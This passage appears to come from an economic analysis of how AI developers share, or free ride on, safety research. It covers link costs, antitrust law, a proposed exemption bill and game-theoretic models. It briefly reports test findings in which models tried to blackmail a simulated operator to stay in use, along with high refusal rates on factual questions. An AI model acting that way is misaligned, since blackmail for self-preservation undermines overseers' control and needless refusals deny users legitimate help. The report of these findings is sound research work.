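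The cost of a link, k, has several parts. Engineers have to adapt the borrowed tool to the company's model. If the link needs the other side's permission, somebody has to negotiate it. Security staff have to check outside code or people, and lawyers have to decide whether the contact is legal. The company may also reveal sensitive information, such as a weakness in its model or a product it has not announced.

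For the largest developers, adapting a tool probably takes a small share of safety staff time. Suppose that fitting one open tool takes three staff-months. Olson estimated that OpenAI had about 200 safety employees, or 2,400 staff-months a year, so the tool would take about 0.1 percent of their annual time. At xAI, where Olson counted two or three people, it would take about 10 percent. The comparison is rough, because one tool replaces only part of a programme and current staffing may be far from the stand-alone level. Still, if a large developer doesn't use another's research, the engineering time is unlikely to be the reason.

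Much of k is also fixed. A lawyer needs about as long to approve one conversation between two research teams as to approve ten. The results for links of variable strength are therefore less reliable, because they assume a link's cost is proportional to its strength.

### An open tool, a joint test and an embedded assessor

Anyone can adopt an open tool without asking or telling its developer. One example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 after trying it on 14 models from several developers. The user describes a situation in ordinary language, one AI system acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. A company that adopts Petri still has to write situations that suit its own products and check whether the scores make sense.

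The joint test by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2025 was a different kind of link. Each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already public. The companies gave each other access through the interface outside programmers use, and relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither company shared its models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so the tests covered evaluations but not interpretability.

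Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to stay in use. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to talk them past their safeguards, and they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

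With an open tool, the link passes on the method, and each company has to do its own runs. In this case the link passed on results, so Anthropic learned how Claude performed on OpenAI's tests without having to obtain, adapt or run them. In the short term, such a link may replace more work than an open tool does, but the results apply only to the models tested, and both companies have since replaced those models. Each company also spent its own staff time on making its rival's models safer, which is unusual.

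This kind of link depends on the rival's continued permission. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a breach of its terms of service, but said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Outside assessors can work inside a developer instead. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and fewer rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

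The developer bears the cost of security checks, supervision and any leak, but someone else may pay the assessors' salaries. METR has said that it took no payment from AI companies for its earlier evaluations, although it used free model access and computing credits. If the same is true of its embedded staff, METR's donors pay for much of this link. Goodfire is a business, so its terms could well be different.

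The table compares the three links. The sizes of the costs are rough judgements.

| | Open tool | 2025 joint test | Embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer receives | A method | Results for its own models | Results for its own models, and advice |
| Access it has to give | None | Public models with fewer safeguards | Internal systems, within an agreed scope |
| Adapting the research | Moderate | Low for the company whose model is under test | Low for the developer, higher for the assessor |
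| Negotiation | None | High | High |
| Security review | Low | Moderate | Very high |
| Antitrust risk | Very low | Moderate | Low |
| Disclosure | None required | A rival publishes the model's faults | An outsider publishes them, after redactions |
| Who pays | The adopter | Each company pays to test the other's models | The developer and the assessor's funders |

METR now works inside two competing developers, which could make it a connector in Galeotti and Goyal's sense. What its staff learn about testing one company's models should help them test the other's, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could therefore benefit from a rival's experience without direct contact between the two.

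### What antitrust law adds to the cost

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) applies these rules to several kinds of joint safety work, including shared tests, incident reports and pooled computing power. The hardest case is an agreement to pause development, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output.

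Sharing a test is much less likely to break the law than agreeing to a pause, but a company still has to check whether a particular exchange is legal, which can be expensive. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the law is too unclear for a company's lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere without review. Legal review takes so long that busy researchers may not ask for it. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

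Companies can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months. They can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. An article in Just Security calls the act a poor fit because companies have to notify the government of a formal arrangement, while safety researchers often need quick, informal contact. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised on a bill to solve this problem, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

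Others think the legal obstacle is smaller. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The 2025 joint test went ahead without an exemption. Felstead suggests that the companies may have limited the test to public models for fear of regulators, but this is a guess, and a company also has an obvious commercial reason not to show a competitor an unreleased model.

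Much of the political argument is about slowing AI development, which has little to do with sharing research. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies, including SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), of coordinating a slowdown. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. Neither the lawsuit nor Ferguson's remark is good evidence that publishing a test suite is legally risky. But the lawsuit does show that private parties are willing to sue, and guidance from a federal agency would not stop them.

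### What the Banks-Schiff bill would change

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would exempt some cooperation from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks:

- a hostile state stealing, copying or weaponizing AI in a way that threatens national security
- AI helping to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
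- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- people losing much of their ability to oversee AI or shut it down
- AI improving itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or benefits a hostile state

Companies could exchange information or assistance about these risks, where assistance includes software, data and staff. A developer could therefore lend a rival an engineer to help install a test, which would reduce adaptation costs as well as legal ones. Companies could also agree to delay or limit AI development, but unlike ordinary sharing, this would require giving the Justice Department written notice first.

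The bill sets conditions that would add to k. A company that receives research must use it for security against the listed risks and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. If sued, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing those risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the activity serving any other purpose. Price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanging price information would remain illegal.

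These conditions would probably help evaluations more than interpretability. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon fits the list almost exactly. An interpretability method may help detect a model that evades oversight, but it may also help engineers build a better product, in which case the company would struggle to prove an exclusive purpose. So the bill might lower k for evaluations and hardly change it for interpretability.

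Developers seem to disagree about how much they need such a law. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists Google among the bill's supporters, whereas OpenAI thinks it can already cooperate. Antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly preferred guidance from the agencies to an exemption. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its contributors' caution conflicts with what some of the largest AI companies have asked for.

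A funder should not count on the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to pass an exemption as part of annual defence legislation, but Claims Journal described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of 2026 as slim. Even if the bill became law, it might not last. It follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, and that law now depends on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

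### What the industry bodies do for sharing

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has organised several efforts to share information, which saves its members from negotiating each exchange separately. But Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and the smaller developers do not belong to it. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns made even members cautious about discussing how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. They had not discussed how to counter it at all.

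Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Common standards could considerably reduce the work of adapting tests. If five developers all use one another's tests, they need 20 separate adaptations, but with a common format they need only five, one per developer. The authority's enforcement powers are undecided, and a standard that companies can ignore would save much less work.

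The White House accord of September 2026 affects sharing only indirectly. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes commitments that include internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. These steps create more work for outside assessors but don't give developers access to each other's research. But if several companies hire the same auditor, it could carry good methods between them.

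### How the substitution rate changes free riding

A cheap link is of little use if the research it provides doesn't replace much of a company's own work. Suppose a hub does h units of research and an adopter does x. With a logarithmic benefit and a cost of 1 per unit, the adopter's payoff is

ln(x + θh) − x − k

As in the fixed network, the adopter's best reply is

x = max(0, 1 − θh)

If the hub does one unit and θ = 0.6, the adopter still does 0.4 units itself. Its payoff is −0.4 − k, compared with −1 if it works alone, so it forms the link only if k is at most 0.6. In general, a link to a hub that does one unit saves the adopter θ units of work, for a net gain of θ − k.

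Small errors therefore matter a lot when the two estimates are close. If k is between 0.2 and 0.4 and θ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the adopter's gain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

The adopter will stop its own research completely only if θh is at least 1, so the hub must do at least 1/θ units, or about 1.67 units at θ = 0.6. A hub will do that much only if its research costs at least 40 percent less than other developers' or if it values research at least two-thirds more.

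When substitution is partial, free riders still do some work themselves, so research can look evenly spread from outside. Take nine identical developers with one-way links, θ = 0.6 and k between 0.24 and 0.6. In one equilibrium, a single hub does one unit of work and the other eight, the adopters, do 0.4 units each, or 3.2 in total. The concentration measure used for the Future of Life Institute's paper count would give about 7.7 equal-sized producers here, even though all eight adopters free ride. The figure for the nine companies in that count was 3.5.

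Published safety research is therefore much more concentrated than this version of the model predicts. One explanation is that an adopter's own 0.4 units are mostly spent adapting and running other people's tests, which seldom leads to a paper. Another is that some companies value safety research too little to do their share or to form a link. We cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting papers.

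### Evaluations: the method transfers but the run does not

To evaluate a model, a company designs a test, runs it on the model, and checks the results. If design accounts for 60 percent of the cost, a company that borrows a finished test saves 60 percent, and θ is 0.6. If only 80 percent of the hub's tests suit the adopter's model, θ falls to 0.48. It may also fall over time, because a published test can end up in the training data of new models, and a good score then means less.

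A funder could estimate the design share by asking a developer how many staff-months it spent on a test before the first full run and how many it spends each time it tests a new model. A test that the developer runs on every new model may have a lower θ than one it runs once, because the work of running it adds up.

Treating evaluations as partly replaceable in this way fails when the hub is large enough, because the formula then predicts that an adopter can stop working altogether. A company must still run tests on its own model, however much research others share. Suppose instead that each unit of evaluations requires 0.6 units of design work, which a company can borrow, and 0.4 units of running tests, which it can't. The table shows what an adopter does under this assumption.

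| Research by the hub | Adopter's own work, from the formula | Adopter's own work if it must run every test | Evaluations the adopter uses if it must run every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

The two versions agree until the hub does more than one unit, after which they predict opposite reactions. A ready-made test costs the adopter only 0.4 per unit instead of 1, so it is worth running more tests than the adopter would have designed itself. The adopter's own work rises until it uses 2.5 units, where the value of another unit equals the 0.4 cost of running it.

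So a hub that writes more tests than it needs can lead other developers to test their models more thoroughly. In this version, outside research crowds out a company's own work on designing tests, as the basic model predicts, but not its work on running them. If AI agents could run and check the tests for almost nothing, adopters would use nearly everything a hub published.

### Interpretability: findings may stay with the model

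The share of the work that transfers is probably smaller for interpretability, because each company has to train and interpret its own sparse autoencoders. Findings about one company's model may also not hold for another's.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons in five versions of a small language model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Only 1 to 5 percent of the neurons had close counterparts in the other versions. Matching single neurons is a strict test, though. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers compared features from sparse autoencoders in two small models and found that many did have close counterparts. General findings about how models represent information may therefore transfer fairly well between models, even though detailed maps of a particular model do not.

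The six-developer example shows how a difference in θ between the two goods can matter. In it, A cares only about evaluations, F cares only about interpretability, and each does one unit of work. Suppose θ is 0.6 for evaluations and, as a guess, 0.3 for interpretability.

| Developer | Taste for interpretability | Value of a link to A | Value of a link to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
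| C | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

At k = 0.5, B, C and D link to A, but nobody links to F, and every developer except A does its own interpretability research. With full substitution and the same linking cost, one equilibrium had a hub for each good, so a low substitution rate for interpretability is enough to remove the hub for that good.

This fits the industry better than a division of labour by topic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have interpretability teams, and independent organisations supply many of the evaluations. However, the same pattern could arise because interpretability is hard without access to a model's internals, or because it helps with hiring.

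### A company may need its own research to use other people's

The model so far assumes that an adopter can use a hub's research no matter how little research it does itself. Cohen and Levinthal rejected this assumption in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) and *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argued that a company's research both creates new knowledge and builds the company's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge from outside. A company without experts may not know which outside results are worth using.

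In their model, a company uses only a fraction of the available outside research, and that fraction rises as the company does more research of its own. They predicted that companies would need to do more of their own research where outside knowledge is harder to absorb. Data on American manufacturers gave this some support. Research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science than with the relevance of applied science, which is easier to use because it is closer to a company's practical needs.

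A simple version of this idea gives an adopter access to

x + h·x/(x + 0.1)

An adopter that does no research of its own can't use any of the hub's work. One that does 0.1 units can use half of it, and one that does 0.3 units can use three-quarters. With this formula, an adopter linked to a hub that does one unit still does about 0.48 units itself, even though each unit it absorbs replaces a full unit of its own. The link is worth about 0.79 to the adopter instead of 1.

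If the hub doubles its research, the adopter cuts its own only to 0.36 units. However large the hub is, the adopter never goes below about 0.27 units. The exact figures depend on the 0.1 in the formula, but the adopter never stops completely. With a fixed θ, the adopter can always free ride fully if the hub is large enough.

There could therefore be a good deal of free riding even if every large developer has an interpretability team, because part of each team's job may be to understand what other teams have found. The number in the formula is probably higher for interpretability than for evaluations, because any competent engineer can run a well-documented test, while judging whether an interpretability result applies to a different model requires someone who could have produced a similar result.

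Low absorptive capacity may also explain why some companies neither publish safety research nor test their models well. They may care about safety but have too few specialists to use what others publish. Even a free tool would make little difference to them until they hired someone who could use it.

### When the producer refuses to share

In the basic model, the adopter alone decides whether to form a link. But a developer that has done useful research can keep it to itself, in which case no reduction in the adopter's costs will create the link. There is some evidence that this happens. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and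 that it should do more to share it.

Neither account proves that companies are hiding important safety results. The embargo covers generative AI in general, and French-Owen's comment is one person's impression from about a year at the company. Much unpublished research may be minor or unfinished. Writing a paper can also take weeks that researchers could spend on something new.

Some research also risks helping attackers get around safeguards or helping competitors build better models, as Delaney and colleagues pointed out.

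Publishing can damage a developer's reputation too. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in a test, and much of the press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude. The joint test that summer found the same behaviour in OpenAI's models. A developer that looks for a problem and reports it may get the blame for something its competitors have not yet looked for. The producer suffers this damage, so a subsidy to adopters doesn't reduce it.

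Suppose the hub loses s by publishing, in staff time, reputation or competitive advantage. There are nine possible adopters, θ is 0.6 and k is 0.3, so each adopter would gain 0.3 and all nine together 2.7. For the developers as a group, publishing is worthwhile whenever s is below 2.7. But the hub receives none of that gain, so it publishes only if better recruitment or some other private reward is worth at least s.

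If the hub doesn't publish, each of the ten developers does as much research as it would alone, and the total rises from 4.6 units to ten. Most of this work is duplicated, and an outsider who counts papers would see less of it.

Developers can also share research privately, through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum or under a confidentiality agreement. This avoids giving attackers instructions and reduces the risk of bad press. But it excludes everyone outside the group, including universities, small companies and the developers with the fewest safety staff.

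## Adding a developer's stake in its rivals' safety

In the model so far, a hub neither gains nor loses when its research makes another company's models safer. Real developers do have a stake in each other's safety. An accident at one company could hurt the others, for example by turning customers and governments against AI in general. But a company with safer models may also win customers from its rivals.

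The net stake, β, combines these two effects. It is a developer's gain when a rival becomes safer, divided by the rival's own gain, and it is negative if the developer loses overall. Suppose a set of tests is worth $100 million to company A. The tests also save company B $15 million in expected losses from an accident at A, but they cost B $5 million in sales. B's net gain is $10 million, so β is 0.1.

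Adding β times each rival's benefit to the payoff gives

payoffᵢ = f(xᵢ + yᵢ) − c·xᵢ − k·ℓᵢ + β·Σ f(xⱼ + yⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other developers. This version is only an illustration, because Galeotti and Goyal's theorems don't cover a payoff of this kind.

### One hub and four adopters

Take one hub with four adopters, the logarithmic benefit and a cost of 1 per unit. A unit of the hub's research fully replaces a unit of an adopter's own, and the hub can't use anything the adopters do. If the hub does x units and the adopters do none, the hub's payoff is

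(1 + 4β)·ln(x) − x

which is highest at x = 1 + 4β. At β = 0, the hub does one unit, as before. At β = 0.1, it does 1.4 units. Each adopter wants only one unit, so the adopters still do nothing. In the basic model, the hub does the same amount of research however many developers use it, but here every additional adopter raises its research by 0.1 units.

At β = −0.1, the formula would give 0.6 units. That is too little for the adopters, so each of them tops it up to one unit. A little more research by the hub is then worth its full cost to each adopter, and the hub loses a tenth of that amount four times over. It stops where

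1/x − 0.4 = 1

or at about 0.71 units, and each adopter does about 0.29. If all developers have the same costs, any negative β makes full specialization fail in this way. At β = −0.1, the adopters stop their own research only if the hub's cost per unit is at least 40 percent below theirs.

| | β = −0.1 | β = 0 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by the hub | 0.71 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Research by each adopter | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
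| Total research | 1.86 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Research each adopter can use | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Research by the hub that would maximise welfare | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Total research is highest when β is negative, but nobody is safer as a result. The adopters can use one unit of research, the same as at β = 0, and the hub has only 0.71. A funder who counted papers would see more research from more companies and could easily mistake this for progress.

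Developers still do too little research when β is positive. At β = 0.1, welfare would be highest with 7 units, because each developer's safety now also has value to four others. The hub does 1.4 units, a fifth of the best amount, which is the same fraction as at β = 0.

The hub has little reason to pay for links either. Suppose it does 1.4 units of research and a fourth developer is deciding whether to link to it. The link would raise that developer's usable research from 1 unit to 1.4 and save it the cost of one unit, so it is worth 1 + ln 1.4, or about 1.34, to that developer. It is worth only 0.1 × ln 1.4, or about 0.03, to the hub. A contribution that small will rarely make the difference when the link costs more than 1.34.

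A link can now be worth more than 1 to an adopter, but only if the hub expects enough users. At k = 1.2, there are two equilibria. In one, all four adopters keep their links to a hub that does 1.4 units. In the other, nobody has linked and every developer does one unit, so a link is worth only 1 and nobody forms the first one.

A hub that can keep its research secret will compare these outcomes with its payoff when nobody adopts its work, which is −1. Letting all four use its work gains the hub about 0.07 at β = 0.1 but loses it about 0.05 at β = −0.1. If a stand-alone programme takes 100 staff-months, a hub with β = 0.1 would spend up to 7 staff-months on publishing, plus whatever publishing is worth to it in hiring and reputation. A hub with β = −0.1 would prefer secrecy even if publishing took no staff time.

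A shared stake can also make up for partial substitution. At θ = 0.6, the hub must do at least 1.67 units of research before adopters stop doing their own. A β of about 0.17 is enough for this with four adopters, and 0.07 is enough with nine, because the hub's stake grows with the number of adopters.

### When an accident hurts everyone

American nuclear utilities are an example of a shared stake. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and passes on lessons from accidents and near misses. Another accident could have turned the public against every plant, so each utility had a reason to help pay for inspecting the others. But most utilities at the time sold electricity in separate territories, so they did not lose customers when another utility's plant became safer. AI developers compete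 for the same customers, so the comparison supports only the positive part of β.

Insurance could make the stake larger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that requiring AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, would in effect make them join a shared safety research venture. If five members split every insured loss equally, an accident at a rival would cost a developer as much as one of its own. Charging riskier members more would weaken this effect.

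The heads of AI companies say they face a common danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. Such statements commit a company to nothing, so they are weak evidence about how it would spend its money.

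In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. A firm that is behind adds no risk, so the leader would gain nothing from making it safer. β can therefore differ from one pair of developers to another.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a catastrophe can start at any of the leading developers and would destroy what all of them have at stake. Reducing the risk from a rival is then worth as much to a developer as reducing the risk from its own work by the same amount. If their stakes are equal, β is 1 before counting any effect on sales. In the example with four adopters, a hub with β = 1 would do 5 units of research, but the best amount is 25.

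Customers might also give developers a stake in their rivals' safety. According to one argument, developers will share safety research but not capability research, because a company gains from a rival's capability failures but loses from its safety failures. If a chatbot can't solve a client's problem, a competitor can win the client by showing that its own product can. But blackmail by a chatbot is rare, so when it happens to a client, a competitor can't easily show that its own product is safer, and the client may give up on AI altogether.

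One reply is that much safety work consists of teaching models which requests to refuse. A model that refuses a harmless request is no better to a customer than one that can't do it, and a rival can quickly show that its own model does the task. More accurate refusals therefore win customers just as better capabilities do. Defenders of the argument answer that teaching refusals is no longer the main use of safety research.

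Each side could be right about a different kind of research. β is probably positive for tests of rare and severe behaviour, and lower or negative for work that makes everyday answers more reliable. But customers may blame a single company even for rare behaviour, as the press did when Anthropic reported that Claude had attempted blackmail in a test.

The prediction about capability research concerns what each developer wants for itself, but Gan also considers what would be safest and finds a surprising benefit in openness. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the risk its research added. In Gan's model, developers then slow down to the pace they would choose together. Gan describes this as an ideal case, since in practice developers publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals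 can read what they publish.

### How much a developer loses to a stronger rival

Research by one company can both help another company's engineers and take away its customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured the two effects separately. They used patents to determine which American firms worked on similar technology, and sales to determine which competed for the same customers. The two groups often differ. IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel had similar technology, for example, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors.

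Firms may also do more research at the same time because their field has become more promising. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which altered the cost of research for some firms more than others. They found that the gain to other firms' technology was larger than the loss to competitors, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research. Their 2010 draft, which covers 1981 to 2001, put the return at 38 percent for society and 20 percent for the firm. It also found technology spillovers in computers, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, but lost business in only two of the three industries.

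*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. It estimated a return on R&D of 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm, with large benefits to other firms' technology and smaller losses from competition.

β measures what comes back to the firm that produced the research, but a technology spillover goes to the firm that uses it, so these figures don't show that β is positive. In these studies, the effect that comes back to the producer is mostly lost business. The 44-percentage-point gap in the later study is a benefit that the producer has no reason to count.

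Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied companies' scientific publications, which are closer to published safety papers. They used patent citations to see who built on about 800,000 of these publications from between 1980 and 2015. Companies did more research when it was useful for their own inventions and less when rivals used it. The hub in the example likewise cuts its research from 1 unit to 0.71 when β is negative. However, the evidence covers commercial science, where a rival's success does not protect the producer from a shared accident.

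Theory gives a rough idea of how large the loss might be. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, several companies sell competing products built on the same AI model, and safety work reduces the cost of accidents such as bad advice to a customer. A company whose costs fall sells more, partly at its rivals' expense. For m identical companies, Tsoy's profit formula implies that a small reduction in one company's costs gives

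β = −γ / (2 + γ(m − 2))

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five companies, β is about −0.1 at γ = 0.3 and −0.19 at γ = 0.9. Even fairly weak competition could therefore produce the value of −0.1 used in the example. Tsoy finds that competition leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits, because part of what each gains is business taken from the others.

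Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where β may be close to 1. Suppose β is 1 for the part of a research programme's value that comes from avoiding a shared catastrophe, and −0.19 for the rest. The overall β is then positive if the first part makes up more than about 16 percent of the total. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines two models with different assumptions. It suggests that a developer could willingly share a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, yet keep to itself a method for reducing everyday mistakes.

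The illustration probably understates the harm from competition in one respect, because β counts only the change in a rival's safety. At β = 0, an adopter is no safer than it would be alone, and the link only saves it money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A rival that gets its safety research from a hub avoids part of that expense and can spend the money on better products.

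### Research links between competitors

In *R&D Networks* (2001), Goyal and Moraga-González studied firms that form research links in pairs, choose how much research to do, and then compete. A link gives both partners the full cost savings from each other's research. If the firms sell in separate markets, it is best for every firm to link to every other, and they will do so on their own. If they compete strongly, they may still all link, although fewer links would give the group higher profits.

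The reason is that a shared saving is worth less to the firm that found it. If five firms sell the same product and face a straight-line demand curve, a firm that cuts its cost per item by one dollar can raise its sales by an amount proportional to 5 when no rival gets the saving. Each rival that also gets it lowers that figure by 1, so it falls to 1 if all four do. Each additional link therefore weakens the firm's incentive to do research.

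This result depends on research making products cheaper or better. It applies fairly well to a safety method that also improves a company's main product, but it has little bearing on a test whose only use is to detect a rare danger.

In *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha 2019), firms choose how secretive to be. New products combine several ideas, and a more open firm learns more from others but also gives away more of its own. The firms end up with just enough contact for ideas to begin spreading widely. Much more contact would greatly increase innovation, but each firm holds back because it considers only its own gains and losses. Adding public innovators, which have no reason to keep secrets, is one remedy in the model. Among the producers of safety research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute come closest to this role.

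### Learning from a rival's launch and relying on a customer

A developer can also free ride by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it privately and release it later. An early release shows everyone whether the system is safe. Because the companies use similar technology, the other company also learns something about its own system.

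This similarity can lead to opposite mistakes. If private testing is imprecise and the technologies are alike, each company may wait for the other to take the risk, and too few release early. If private testing is precise, companies have less to learn from a rival's release, but the first to market still gets more customers, so both may release too soon. Choi and colleagues find that such a race becomes more likely as the technologies become more similar.

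Shared evaluations could affect both conditions, because they make private testing more precise and may lead companies to build similar safeguards. Choi and colleagues find that more precise testing doesn't always make a race less likely. A company with better tests knows more about a system before releasing it, but its reward for being first doesn't change.

Companies that build products on someone else's model are another possible source of free riding. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a company that creates a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it to a field such as medicine. The creator makes the model somewhat safe, the specialist improves it, and they share the revenue.

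If a law sets a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone, the creator can do less safety work, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without the law. A suitable standard for both companies avoids this and can leave both better off. The creator's response resembles an adopter's best reply, except that the creator leaves the work to a company further down the chain.

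Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion for a setting without a law. A model's creator pays for safety work that benefits every company using the model, but recovers only part of the value through fees, so it may invest too little. Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak standards backfire, and attributes the difference partly to their simpler treatment of costs and competition.

### Safer rivals may also move faster

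A developer's gain from a rival's safety depends on how the rival responds. In Gan's model, three developers decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If the developers race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

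Gan then makes safety research 25 percent more productive for every developer, as good shared tools might. If development stayed at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the developers respond by devoting 61 percent of their computing power to capabilities, up from 50 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, faster development cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. A hub that wants its rivals to be safer therefore gets less from sharing its research than it would if they didn't speed up in response.

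Two changes to Gan's model show how much a shared stake could achieve. If each developer fully counted the risk its own research adds, but still competed for customers, the chance of catastrophe would be 33 percent. If developers stopped competing on speed, but each counted only a third of the risk it adds, the chance would be 12 percent. Competition seems to matter more than how much of the risk each developer counts. However, Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at an assumed speed, and this choice largely determines how important competition appears.

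Having more developers could make the problem worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. In the public-goods model, by contrast, an extra adopter does no damage, and when β is positive it leads the hub to do more research.

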